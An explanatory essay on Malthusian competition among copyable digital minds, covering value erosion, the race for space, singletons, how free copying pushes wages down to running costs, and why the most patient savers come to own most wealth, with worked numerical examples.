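# Malthusian Competition, the Cosmic Commons and the Case Against a Market Order

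## What the argument against an unregulated market claims

Malthusian competition is competition among agents whose numbers can grow faster than the resources they live on. It is named after the English political economist Thomas Robert Malthus (1766–1834), who thought that population growth tended to keep workers poor. Over the last two centuries, workers in much of the world grew richer instead, because economies grew faster than populations. A small body of work, much of it by the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is about what would happen if populations began to outgrow economies because minds ran on computers and could copy themselves almost instantly, and if settlers left Earth to claim the stars. The worry is that competition among free and independent agents could then strip the future of most of its value without anybody intending it.

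Laid out in order, the argument has five steps.

1. Copying a digital mind is cheap, so the number of digital workers keeps rising for as long as one more of them can earn more than its running cost, which is mainly the price of hardware, energy and space. Wages end up at that cost. This is a Malthusian condition, a state in which income only just covers survival.
2. Some agents spend part of what they have on things that do not help them multiply, such as music or leisure. Others don't, and they grow faster. Over many generations, values that fail to raise fitness disappear. (Fitness here is the rate at which an agent, lineage or practice increases its numbers or holdings relative to others.) The name for this loss is value erosion.
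3. Where resources have no owner, rivals pay heavily to arrive first, and what they pay uses up much of what the prize was worth. The biggest prize of this kind is the matter and energy of space.
4. No participant can stop any of this alone, since whoever holds back just leaves more for the others.
5. So if anything is to stop it, it must be some form of coordination above the market.

The claims about wages, values and races depend on each other less than the list suggests. Selection against music lovers can also happen among the rich, though probably more slowly, and well-paid settlers can waste a fortune racing each other. Showing that wages would stay high therefore answers only one part of the argument. The claim that nobody can stop the process alone matters more, because the whole case for coordination depends on it. If a group could keep its wages, values and share of space while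 ignoring everybody else, it would not need an authority above the market.

### Terms

- In a *market order*, many independent owners allocate resources by trade and no authority steers the outcome. Nobody decides how many bakeries a city should have, and people still find bread.
- A *multipolar order* has several independent powers at the top and no one over them, like today's system of states.
- A *commons* is a resource that many can use and nobody can close off, like a pasture open to a whole village. The *cosmic commons* is the unowned matter and energy of space, open to whoever gets there first.
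- An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a deal. A paper mill and a printer agree on a price, and the mill's waste water runs past a village that had no say.
- A *collective action problem* arises when one person collects the whole benefit of an act while a group bears some of the cost. A herder who puts another cow on the village pasture keeps all of its milk, and every herder loses a little grass.

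Bostrom coined the remaining term, *singleton*, which he defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The idea is broader than world government. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that no rival could thwart, or a moral code that enough agents followed and enforced on one another. However, a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. Every singleton could solve coordination problems at the scale of a civilization.

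A singleton can coexist with a market. Bostrom allows for one that does little more than guarantee security in the background, and trade could continue under it much as it does within states. The dispute is over whether there needs to be an authority over the traders that can change the terms on which they trade.

### Poverty, lost values and waste

Low wages, lost values and wasted resources are all reasons to dislike an outcome, but an economist would count only the waste as a clear market failure. The economist's test is Pareto efficiency, which an outcome meets if nobody can gain without somebody else losing.

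When a new copy offers to do a job for less, the worker who held the job loses and the employer or the customer gains. This transfers money without wasting anything. Economists call an effect that works through prices a pecuniary externality. The economist Jacob Viner first distinguished these from technical externalities, like the mill's waste water. *A Tale of Two Externalities*, an essay on the site Libertarianism.org, uses the distinction to explain why an effect on third parties does not by itself establish a market failure. So a market can be efficient even if wages fall to the cost of running a copy, and the result can still be horrific. The efficiency test also fits this case badly, because it compares how the same people fare under two arrangements, and free copying changes who exists. Whether a trillion workers who barely get by make a worse world than a billion comfortable ones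 is a question in population ethics, and no answer to it would show that a market is inefficient.

Lost values are harder to classify as a market failure. Suppose one family spends a tenth of its income on music while its neighbours invest theirs. After enough generations, the neighbours' descendants own nearly everything. But the family got the music it preferred to a larger fortune, and nobody broke a contract or polluted a river. The objection has to come from someone outside those choices who cares what the world is like afterwards. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) does identify a narrower inefficiency. A million people might all want minds with a capacity for enjoyment to exist in the far future, but each sees that a single contribution would make almost no difference and spends the money on something else, so the minds die out. This is a standard case of an undersupplied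 public good. The size of the failure depends on how much people would pay for a future they won't see, which nobody knows.

The race for unowned resources fails the test. In an invented example, ten rivals want the same star system, which is worth 100 units to any of them. Each has one chance in ten of getting there first and will spend up to 10 units on a faster ship, so together they may spend 100 units to win 100. Economists call this loss rent dissipation. If the rivals drew lots instead, each would have the same chance and keep the 10 units. Judged before the draw, every rival gains from the switch and nobody loses. But someone has to enforce the lottery, and if enforcement cost more than 100 units, the race would be better. Much of the argument therefore depends on the cost of enforcing claims.

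A defender of markets can concede the waste without giving up much in principle, since a standard remedy for a commons is to give it owners, who can then trade. Bargaining can even deal with some externalities directly. The International Monetary Fund's magazine Finance & Development gives the example of a landlord who pays a polluter to emit less and recovers the money in higher rents. But better property titles do not answer the moral objection to a poor or joyless world, which needs a moral argument on both sides.

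### Origins

The claim about wages comes from Malthus, who argued that when workers are paid more, more of their children survive, and the extra workers drive pay back down. He was less gloomy than his reputation suggests, and Bostrom quotes the little-read 1803 edition of his essay on population, in which he calls the prospects of easing the problem "far from being entirely disheartening". The race for space comes from *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998). Hanson wanted to know whether the absence of visible aliens fits with a past wave of colonization, and he modelled how colonists would behave if they expanded for long enough with nobody enforcing property rights in empty star systems. He was not arguing against markets. Bostrom, whom Hanson thanks for comments on that paper, combined the race with the fall in wages and the loss of values in *The Future of Human Evolution*, which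 circulated as a draft in 2001. He concluded that if competition leads somewhere terrible by default, only a singleton could prevent it. In his note on singletons, published in a journal in 2006, he cites Hanson's model as a prediction of what would happen without one. This slightly overstates the model, because Hanson assumed only that there were no enforceable rights in virgin territory, and he listed property rights and other coordination among colonies as subjects for later research. In a later restatement, Hanson (2008) made the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era, which leaves the form of the coordination open.

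### What could prevent it

*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, by Guive Assadi of the Center for the Governance of AI, defines an *evolutionary future* as one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The definition excludes competition that somebody set up on purpose, such as elections, and compromises that fully satisfy nobody. An evolutionary future might be good, and it would count as value erosion only if it fell drastically short of what was possible.

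The choosers in this definition are the people who exist before the process, not those who emerge from it. In Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, a podcast interview about the paper, Assadi says it is a reasonable bet that the agents who end up in such a world will find it reasonable. Their approval would therefore not settle whether the outcome meets the definition.

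Assadi's historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so there were more of them, and they tended to win when the two groups fought over land. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming, even though early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease. Assadi offers this as a plausible reading of the evidence, and no one can know what Stone Age foragers would have chosen. Still, the example relies on no exotic assumptions, and it gives the general pattern a precedent.

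Any of three conditions could, in principle, prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could use its monopoly on force to ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that people don't want. Strong multilateral coordination could do the same by agreement among equals. Assadi borrows a small-scale example from the political economist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They policed the scheme themselves, since a fisher who found somebody else in his spot had a strong reason to object. The third condition is defence dominance, which means that holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it. A community could then ignore its competitors and survive. The Andaman Islanders may have been in that position before ocean-going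 ships could reach them.

Bostrom concludes that only a singleton will do, but he counts a stable alliance of leading powers as one, so a treaty strong enough to satisfy Assadi might well qualify. Much of the difference between this conclusion and Assadi's seemingly more permissive list is therefore verbal. The list's substantive addition is defence dominance, because it challenges the claim that nobody can opt out alone. Defence dominance protects what a community already holds but not resources that nobody holds yet, and if first possession becomes permanent, arriving first is worth even more.

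Assadi is not opposed to markets either. In another essay, *The case for AI property rights*, he argues that AIs with property would have a stake in the existing legal system, and that expropriation is unattractive even when it is easy, because everyone fears being next. If he is right, a market order already contains a good deal of coordination against expropriation, but wages can fall and slow selection can occur without anyone's property being seized.

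Assadi's conditions also yield a rough calculation. If an evolutionary future is certain when all three are missing, its probability cannot be lower than the probability that all three are missing:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the other two)

Assadi recommends no values, so the ones used here are invented. If the chance of no world government is 0.6, the chance that strong coordination is then missing too is 0.7, and the chance that defence also has no strong advantage is 0.5, the product is 0.21. Somebody with these beliefs should therefore give an evolutionary future at least a 21 percent chance. This is a minimum because a world government might exist and still allow such a future by declining to interfere. Anyone who thinks extinction or a seizure of power by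 uncontrolled AI could come first has to lower the figure. If the chance of that is 10 percent, also an invented value, the minimum becomes 0.21 × 0.9, or about 19 percent.

Assadi concludes that dismissing the possibility takes a specific set of highly confident beliefs about the future. This is slightly too strong, because someone who is only 80 percent sure at each stage gets 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008. But so low a figure is hard to defend, because the probability at each later stage is conditional on the earlier outcomes. Hidden information and unenforceable promises make treaties hard to reach, and they would also make it hard for states to merge into a world government. A world where no such government ever forms is therefore likely to be one where treaties also fail, so a person who estimates the chances separately and multiplies them will usually get too low a figure.

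The more serious doubt concerns the premise that an evolutionary future is certain once all three conditions are missing. Unsteered competition might lead to a world that people would gladly have chosen beforehand, and by Assadi's written definition that would not be an evolutionary future. He grants on Hear This Idea that an unsteered process can still lead to a welcome outcome, and says that his focus is on whether choice is possible at all. On that reading, the premise is nearly true by definition, and the 21 percent is the chance of losing control. Finding the chance of an outcome almost nobody would have chosen requires multiplying by a fourth factor, the probability that unsteered competition leads to one. If that probability is one half, again an invented figure, the 21 percent falls to about 10.

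## Why free copying drives wages down to running costs

If a digital lawyer earns 20 dollars an hour and costs 2 dollars an hour to run, a second copy of her would bring in almost 18 dollars an hour more than it costs. Somebody will therefore want to make one, whether the lawyer herself, an employer, or a lender who expects a share of the copy's wages. To win clients, each new copy charges slightly less, until the wage falls to 2 dollars an hour and nobody would gain by making another.

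How many copies this takes depends on how quickly new workers push the wage down. Suppose the wage in dollars is w = 20/√n, where n is the size of the workforce relative to its starting size. The wage then reaches 2 dollars when the workforce has grown a hundredfold. That takes fewer than seven doublings, since seven would multiply the workforce by 128.

| Workers per original worker | Hourly wage | Hourly gain from one more copy | Total wages per original worker | Income of other owners per original worker |
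|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | $18 | $20 | $20 |
| 4 | $10 | $8 | $40 | $40 |
| 16 | $5 | $3 | $80 | $80 |
| 100 | $2 | $0 | $200 | $200 |

The other owners are the people who own whatever else production needs, such as land and buildings. If each worker earns what the last one hired adds to output, the square-root rule gives workers half of all output. With copying, output per original worker rises from 40 dollars an hour to 400, and the amount left after running costs rises from 38 dollars to 200. This remainder is largest exactly where copying stops, so the process is efficient in the economist's sense. But the part of it that workers keep falls from 18 dollars to nothing.

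Human populations can grow a hundredfold too, but at 1.5 percent a year that takes about three centuries, and demand for labour grows in the meantime. If rising demand lifted the wage for any given number of workers by 3 percent a year, the workforce in this example would have to grow by about 6 percent a year just to hold the wage at 20 dollars. A computer factory might be able to sustain that rate, though human families can't.

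### Who would agree to be copied

Free copying drives wages down only if someone is willing to be copied, but a few people are enough. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) considers an upload (a computer model of a particular person's brain that behaves as that person would) who works as a contract lawyer and has no strong feelings about having more people like herself around. She agrees to be copied if she thinks the copy's life will be worth living, which requires some minimum income. If wages are far enough above that minimum, she agrees even when the copy starts life in debt for its own hardware.

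Most uploads might refuse these terms, but copies of the few who accept can fill the whole trade, provided there are too many of them to collude to keep wages up. The wage then falls to nearly the lowest that any capable upload lawyer will accept, and a large share of all contract lawyers are copies of that lawyer.

Hanson distinguishes two possible limits to this process. Copying reaches a values limit when almost no capable upload thinks more copies are worth making at the going wage. It reaches a subsistence limit when a lower standard of living would reduce a worker's productivity so much that she could not afford even that standard. He thinks the values limit would hold only at first, since uploads who accept a harder life multiply faster and lenders would seek them out. But he does not expect uploads to become as poor as possible, because a lineage that copies itself recklessly ends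 up with less wealth, and eventually fewer members, than one that invests. At the subsistence limit, running costs include not only electricity but also any rest and company a worker needs to do her job well.

Estimates of how close wages come to the limit differ more than the word "subsistence" suggests. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, estimates that once about a thousand scanned humans compete for jobs, and a thousand useful tweaks to their minds exist, almost all wages for ems (his term for brain emulations) will be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. In MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he says that wages would barely cover the cost of an em's existence. In the worked example, six or seven workers per original are enough to bring the wage down to 8 dollars an hour, four times the running cost. That wage leaves each worker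 6 dollars an hour to spend as she likes, while one that barely covered her existence would leave almost nothing. A review on the blog Bayesian Investor, also titled *The Age of Em* (2016), interprets Hanson as hinting at wages 50 percent above subsistence rather than 1 percent.

Talent does little to protect an em's wages. In a passage from the book that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson explains that the most skilled em can be as plentiful as any other, so the premium for being clever or charming mostly disappears. Employers would still have to pay for training. Employers today hire fewer lawyers because lawyers cost more than janitors, but an em economy would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

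### The floor keeps moving

Running cost depends on the price of computing, which has been falling for decades. In 2001 Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, derived what this does to wages. Once investors start buying machines that can replace workers, a machine has to earn interest on its price and also make up for the value it loses as newer machines get cheaper:

wage = price of the machine × (interest rate + yearly rate at which the price falls)

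Hanson assumes that computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of about 35 percent a year. If a machine costs 10,000 dollars and the interest rate is 5 percent (both invented figures), the machine must earn about 4,000 dollars a year to cover interest and the fall in its price. A human who does the same work earns the same amount. Two years later, both earn about 2,000 dollars a year. With Hanson's other values, world output grows by 45 percent a year instead of 4.3 percent, and the number of machine workers has to double about every ten months.

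For existing AI systems the decline has been faster and much harder to measure. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task and the level. These are prices per unit of text, and they fell partly because developers found smaller models that did equally well on a test. An em's mind is more or less fixed by assumption, so its running cost would fall mainly with the price of hardware. A high test score also doesn't show that a system can do a job.

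A falling wage floor affects copies and humans differently. If running cost drops from 2 dollars to 1, a copy that earns 1 dollar can still buy all the computing it needs, but a human's food and shelter don't get cheaper just because chips do. Copies may even do well for a while. In the worked example, the workforce has to quadruple each time the cost halves for wages to fall to the new floor, and if factories can't keep up, wages stay above it.

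### What happens to human wages

Recent models of full automation mostly concern humans who compete with machines. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to perform them. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is their term for AI that can do every task a human can.) At first automation raises wages, since cheap machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. But workers crowd into fewer and fewer of those tasks. In one of their examples, with ten units of capital for each unit of labour, wages climb until machines do a little over 80 percent of tasks and then fall by about 85 percent. They reach their lowest level when machines do ten elevenths of the tasks and still cannot do the remaining 9 percent or so.

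Korinek and Suh also find that wages can rise forever if there is always a thick enough tail of harder tasks and investment keeps up with automation. I think copyable minds mostly rule this out, since a copy of a human can by definition do whatever the human does. The exceptions are jobs that people choose to reserve for humans, such as those of priests and judges.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a seemingly happier result. In his model, a human wage settles at the value of the computing power needed to replicate the work. In effect, workers rent out computing power they were born with. Labour's share of income goes to zero as computing grows, yet total human wages end up at least as high as before AGI. To prove the wage result, he imagines moving some workers to a zone without AGI, where they would produce what they used to. In a competitive economy no such move can raise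 output, so the workers must already be adding at least that much where they are.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they use different baselines. Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy that has no computing power. Korinek and Suh measure the collapse from a peak that workers reach with abundant machines, and in their model full automation returns the wage to its level before any automation. Workers today already benefit from many machines, so Restrepo's guarantee does not rule out a steep pay cut. The guarantee also covers only humans. A digital worker has to spend its whole wage on the computing that a human gets free.

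Restrepo's proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If production also needs land and energy, workers in the separate zone have to bid for them against the AGI economy, and the proof fails. Restrepo grants this but expects AGI to expand the supply of both. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* is more pessimistic about the long run. It considers it highly plausible that human wages will fall below subsistence once technological progress slows and investment can no longer add land or energy. For a population that can copy itself without limit, it seems safer to assume that land and energy will eventually run short, though this could take a long time.

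Full automation does not have to mean low wages if machines are imperfect substitutes for people. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* describes an economy that can grow without workers, though they remain useful. An invented example is output = K + √(KL), where K is capital and L is labour. With one worker and 100 units of capital, the wage is 5 and labour gets just under 5 percent of output. With 10,000 units, the wage rises to 50 while labour's share falls to about half a percent. This might describe humans working alongside machines very different from them, but not a worker competing with her own copies, because they are almost perfect substitutes for her.

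### Wages and income

A person can lose her wage and still get richer. In the worked example, the income of the other owners rises tenfold while the wage falls tenfold. Hanson expects humans in the em era to live like retirees, with a shrinking share of the world's wealth but a total that grows quickly. In *What the Future Holds*, Caplan makes the same point, writing that the machines earn only subsistence while biological humans consume far more because they own much besides their labour.

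This requires people to own assets before wages fall. Hanson suggests letting workers trade fractions of their future wages for shares in investment funds, but admits that many may not bother and will later demand that politicians fix the mistake. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) warns that even a broad portfolio is no guarantee, since much of the growth may go to new firms that existing shareholders don't own.

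Humans who own nothing are in serious trouble before the seventh doubling. If a person needs 5 dollars an hour to live, the wage falls to that level after four doublings. Copies are still very profitable to make at that point, so copying continues and the wage drops below what she needs. She would then depend on relatives, charity or the state, unless customers wanted a human for the job. Bostrom notes in a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014), reproduced on the blog Afflictor, that some buyers already pay more for handmade goods and might likewise prefer human artists or athletes. In Hanson's growth model, human wages keep rising with world output if such services hold a constant share of it, but nobody knows whether they would.

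### Whether subsistence lives are bad

Hanson replies to the charge of mass poverty by arguing that poor ems may have good lives. They spend their leisure in beautiful virtual worlds, and he argues that they need not suffer hunger, sickness or physical pain. In his earlier essay, he compares uploads who make many poor copies to parents who choose the expense of children over a life of leisure. Most humans before the industrial era also lived on Malthusian wages, and it would be odd to conclude that almost none of their lives were worth living.

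If welfare adds up across people, the value of copying workers depends largely on whether their lives are better or worse than nothing. A hundred workers at 2 dollars an hour are better than one at 20 as long as each of their lives contains more than a hundredth as much good as the one worker's. But if each life is slightly worse than nothing, a hundred of them are a hundred times as bad as one.

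The wage alone can't settle that. Competition protects whatever makes workers productive, but not comforts that cost money and add nothing to output. Hanson thinks productive people tend to be happier, which would be reassuring if it held for ems. The workers' own testimony is weaker evidence than it looks, because copying selects people who are willing to work for little. Some of them will love their lives, but others may accept the same wage out of compulsion or fear of being switched off. Hanson thinks that if torture or drugs could make uploads more pliable, someone would probably use them, although he suspects that ordinary human variety makes this unnecessary.

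Copying also raises a question of consent, because the original agrees to the copying but the copy inherits the debt. They have the same memories and values at the moment of copying, so the copy would presumably have signed too, but she may no longer agree after ten years of repayments.

### Taxes and endowments

Caplan complains on Econlib that Hanson sidelines the welfare of biological humans, whom his readers care about. Yet their poverty is the easiest part of the problem to fix without giving up the market. In the worked example, a 10 percent tax on the other owners raises 20 dollars an hour for each original worker, which replaces her entire lost wage. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns. Hanson would rather tax uploads and their copies than ban them, and give the money to those who lose out.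 He notes that, if each copy is counted separately, this takes from the poor to give to the relatively rich. He also warns that especially heavy taxes on uploads could be unwise, because segregated, resentful groups are the ones that revolt.

Helping the copies themselves is much harder. Suppose the state pays every worker 1 dollar an hour, copies included. Making another copy is now profitable until the wage falls to 1 dollar, which happens at 400 workers per original. The payments then cost 400 dollars an hour per original worker, which is the other owners' entire income. The state has to tax all of it away, and each worker still has exactly 2 dollars. Bostrom makes the general point in *Superintelligence* that if new minds draw on a common pool, their numbers grow until the pool runs short. The result would be different if whoever made a copy had to endow it with their own money, but that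 requirement would limit copying, and a single country that refused to impose it could undercut all the others.

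## Why the most patient savers end up owning most wealth

Once copying has pushed wages down to running costs, everything above those costs goes to the owners of land, buildings and machines. In the long run, who those owners are depends on who saves. In 1928, the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured what would happen if families lived forever and differed in their discount rates, the yearly rates at which they value later consumption less than present consumption. At a rate of 2 percent, a meal 35 years from now counts half as much as one today. Families with discount rates below the interest rate keep saving, while those with rates above it keep running down their wealth. The economy settles only when neither group can go any further. Ramsey expected to find "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level", as quoted in *On Ramsey's conjecture* (Mitra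 and Sorger, 2013). By bliss he meant an income so high that more of it would add nothing.

Ramsey's argument covered only an economy already in a steady state. *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker, 1980) turned it into a theorem by adding the condition that nobody can borrow. In its model, every household earns a wage and foresees prices correctly, and one household is more patient than the rest. The economy has exactly one steady state, in which the most patient household owns all the capital and every other household spends exactly its wages. The interest rate then equals the most patient household's discount rate. If it were higher, that household would save more, and the extra capital would push the rate back down.

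The ban on borrowing protects impatient households. Truman Bewley showed in 1982 that, without it, the consumption of all but the most patient households falls to zero after a finite time, because they have already borrowed against everything they will ever earn. In a world of free copying, the ban protects them much less, because a wage that only covers running costs is already Ramsey's subsistence level.

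Becker's theorem describes a steady state, which an economy might never reach. In versions of the model where time moves in steps, economists have found equilibria that cycle forever, and even one in which the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital. Mitra and Sorger proved that this cannot happen if time is continuous, as in Ramsey's original model. In that case, the most patient household owns everything from some finite date onwards. Real owners can change their spending on any day, so the continuous version is probably the better guide.

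### How quickly two fortunes diverge

The speed is easiest to work out for owners who live entirely off their wealth and have logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of their consumption adds the same satisfaction. The interest rate is r, and each owner has a discount rate ρ, wealth W and yearly consumption c.

1. If she puts off spending a dollar for a year, she earns r but values the result less by ρ. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth 1/c to her, so she is content with her plan only if her consumption grows at the rate r − ρ.
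2. The plan has to use up exactly what she owns. Consumption that starts at c and grows at r − ρ has a present value of c/ρ. Setting this equal to W gives c = ρW, so she spends the fraction ρ of her wealth each year.
3. Her wealth earns rW and loses ρW, so it grows at r − ρ.

If two owners A and B earn the same return, the interest rate cancels out of the comparison:

W_A / W_B = (starting ratio) × e^((ρ_B − ρ_A) × years)

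If two owners start with equal fortunes and have discount rates of 1 and 2 percent, after 500 years the more patient one is e⁵, or about 148, times as rich as the other and holds more than 99 percent of their combined wealth. After 70 years she is only twice as rich, so the process is easy to miss within a lifetime. A head start for the less patient owner only delays the outcome. Even if the patient owner begins with a millionth of the other's fortune, she catches up after about 1,400 years.

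### Accuracy, optimism and growth

Real owners also differ in how well they invest. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, survey what happens when owners bet on uncertain events. Their own first result, from 1992, is that wealth flows to the rule with the highest expected growth in its share of the total. A trader who saves at the highest rate and divides her bets according to the true probabilities follows such a rule. In later work they found that, if the economy stays within fixed bounds and people can bet on every event, an owner's long-run fate depends on a survival index:

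survival index = log of the discount factor − inaccuracy of beliefs

The first term is roughly minus the discount rate. The inaccuracy is the relative entropy between the truth and the owner's beliefs, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the believed one. Every owner whose index is below the highest eventually loses all their wealth.

If owners bet once a year on a fair coin, believing that heads has a 55 percent chance slows the growth of an owner's wealth by about half a percentage point a year, and believing 60 percent slows it by about two. An owner with a discount rate of 1 percent who believes 55 percent therefore still outgrows a perfectly informed owner with a rate of 2 percent, and market prices end up reflecting her mistake. If she believes 60 percent, she falls behind. Mistaken beliefs slow growth with every bet, while impatience slows it at a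 fixed yearly rate, so accuracy would probably matter much more than patience among minds that trade thousands of times a day.

A mistaken belief can even increase a person's share of wealth when others cannot bet against it. Blume and Easley construct an economy with a single asset and two equally patient buyers. One correctly expects his money to double each period, and the other wrongly expects it to triple. The optimist saves more because of his error, so his wealth grows faster, and after ten periods the accurate buyer's share of their combined wealth has fallen from half to less than 2 percent.

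In a growing economy, it also matters how quickly an owner tires of extra consumption. Economists measure this with γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher for people who tire faster. Under the version of the index for growing economies, the winner among owners with accurate beliefs is the one with the lowest ρ + γg, where ρ is the discount rate and g is the growth rate. If g is 3 percent, an owner with a discount rate of 1 percent and a γ of 2 scores 7, while one with a discount rate of 2 percent and a γ of 1 scores 5 and wins. The first owner cares more about the future, but she expects to be so rich then that she sees little point in saving. At the 45 percent growth in Hanson's model of machine workers, a difference of only 0.1 in γ matters as much as 4.5 percentage points of discount rate. In a very fast-growing economy, most wealth might therefore go to owners who are slow to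 tire of extra consumption, even if they aren't especially patient.

### Selection among families

Biological selection favours families with more descendants, and saving too much can leave a family with fewer. In 1990, Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart asked what discount rate selection would favour. According to Collins's summary in *Natural selection and saving* (2013), they concluded that selection leads to the golden rule of saving, the saving rate that gives every generation the highest consumption it can permanently sustain. The matching discount rate equals the population's long-run growth rate, which they put at between zero and a few percent a year, using European figures since 1500. Collins points out that people in rich Western countries save much less than the golden rule requires.

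The anthropologist Alan Rogers got a similar figure in 1994. He argued that natural selection implies a long-term real interest rate of about 2 percent a year, which corresponds to halving the value of the future with each generation. A natural explanation is that a child carries only half of each parent's genes. A digital copy would inherit everything, so it would not have this reason for impatience.

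Fast population growth favours impatience instead, since a copy made today may itself have been copied by next year. If Hansson and Stuart's rule applied to Hanson's machine workers, whose number doubles about every ten months, selection would favour a discount rate of roughly 80 percent a year. Those who become most numerous could therefore be quite different from those who end up owning most wealth.

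*Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate* (Stefanski and Trew, 2024) is the main attempt to find selection for patience in historical data. Real interest rates fell from 11 or 12 percent in the fourteenth century to 2 or 3 percent today. In standard theory, the interest rate is the growth rate of consumption plus people's discount rate. Growth was close to zero until about 1800 and then rose, which should have pushed interest rates up. Stefanski and Trew infer that people's discount rates fell.

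Stefanski and Trew's explanation is that patient parents have more children and pass on their patience. They cite studies from Denmark and Bangladesh which found that patience runs in families. For the link with fertility, they used a German survey in which around 30,000 people rated their own patience from 0 to 10. Those who rated themselves as more patient had more children, even after controls for age, income, gender and household status.

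Stefanski and Trew then built a model in which dynasties compete for a fixed amount of land. Parents divide their income between consumption, children and land to bequeath to them, and each child inherits its parents' discount rate. An early version, *Patience Breeds Interest* (2019), derived the same exponential divergence as in the two-fortunes example, but in the number of people as well as their consumption. They set the model to match today's distribution of patience and worked backwards to the medieval one. In the 2023 version, selection for patience explains most of the fall in interest rates over seven centuries. The model also roughly reproduces the historical link between the size of bequests and the number of surviving children.

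I find this suggestive but far from conclusive. There is no survey data on patience from 1300, so the medieval distribution comes from the model. The German data might also reflect reverse causation, since raising children could make people more patient, or at least more likely to say they are. Interest rates could also have fallen because default risk fell, but Stefanski and Trew reply that the return on English farmland, a very safe asset even in the Middle Ages, fell from about 10 percent to 1 or 2. So selection is a plausible cause of the decline, though they estimate that the most patient dynasties would need millennia to take over completely.

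### What could stop the divergence

A flat wealth tax doesn't stop this concentration of wealth, because it takes the same percentage of both fortunes and the ratio between them keeps growing. In the example with discount rates of 1 and 2 percent, a progressive tax that takes an extra percentage point a year from the larger fortune would hold the ratio constant, provided each owner keeps spending the same share of their wealth as before. This extra tax is modest compared with what it prevents, but it requires a tax authority that the richest owner can't escape or buy.

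Expropriation works differently. If a family has a 1 percent chance each year of losing its whole fortune, its chance of still having it after 500 years is about 1 in 148. For any single patient family, this cancels the 148-to-1 advantage. But if many families of both kinds face the same independent risk, patient families as a group still gain on impatient ones. They stop gaining only if thieves and governments go after large fortunes more often than small ones, which may well happen.

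A patient family can also lose its fortune through its heirs. If each generation has a 10 percent chance of producing a spendthrift who ruins the family, only about 12 percent of families keep their fortune for twenty generations. A digital owner that could run indefinitely, or copy its values exactly, would not have this problem, so the result may apply much better to such minds than to any human dynasty so far.

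Fear of extinction affects who gets richest while the world survives. Someone who expects a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction has a reason to spend an extra 1 percent of her wealth each year. An otherwise identical owner who ignores the risk saves that 1 percent, and if the world survives for 500 years, he becomes 148 times as rich as she is. So in the worlds that survive, wealth tends to end up with people who ignored the risk.

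Finally, discount rates may change with wealth. If people become less patient as they get richer, the wealth gap stops growing once the richer owner's discount rate rises to match the poorer owner's. But wealth may instead make people more patient, a theory Stefanski and Trew discuss, and then an early lead could matter more than inborn patience.

### Patient owners and patient altruists

Patience is not a moral merit, since even a miser can be patient, but a patient person's saving may still help other people. In Becker's economy, a lower discount rate for the top saver means more capital and therefore higher wages for everyone else. If capital earns a third of income and depreciates by 5 percent a year, replacing a top saver whose discount rate is 2 percent with one whose rate is 1 percent raises wages by about 8 percent. Mitra and Sorger also proved that every equilibrium in the continuous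 version is efficient, however unequal it is. Under free copying, though, wages would not rise, because more capital would just lead to more copies.

The derivation doesn't require consumption to be selfish, so it also applies to a charitable fund. *Should Patient Philanthropists Invest Differently?*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts donations as a philanthropist's consumption and argues that philanthropists should not discount the future merely because it is later. They still have other reasons to discount, including extinction, expropriation and the possibility that their successors will spend the money on something else. The essay also relies on a 1969 result by the economist Robert Merton that, under standard assumptions, the discount rate affects how fast an investor should spend but not which assets she should hold. A patient philanthropist therefore increases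 her share of wealth by giving less each year, without needing to be a better investor than anyone else.

How much a patient saver can gain depends on how impatient everybody else is. Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2014), in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, compared the prices of homes in Britain and Singapore that buyers own forever with those of homes that buyers own for a fixed term. Homes with 100-year leases sold for at least 10 percent less than otherwise identical homes owned forever, which implies that buyers discount income a century away by less than 2.6 percent a year. Part of that rate also compensates buyers for risk. If a patient saver's only advantage were 2.6 percentage points a year, her wealth relative to those buyers would double about every 27 years, and if she started with a millionth of their wealth, she would need more than 500 years to catch up.

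Altruists may have another advantage in a growing economy. Extra spending on herself soon adds little to a person's well-being, but someone who wants to help a billion strangers can do almost as much good with her second billion dollars as with her first. This gives her a low γ, at least while there are people left to help.

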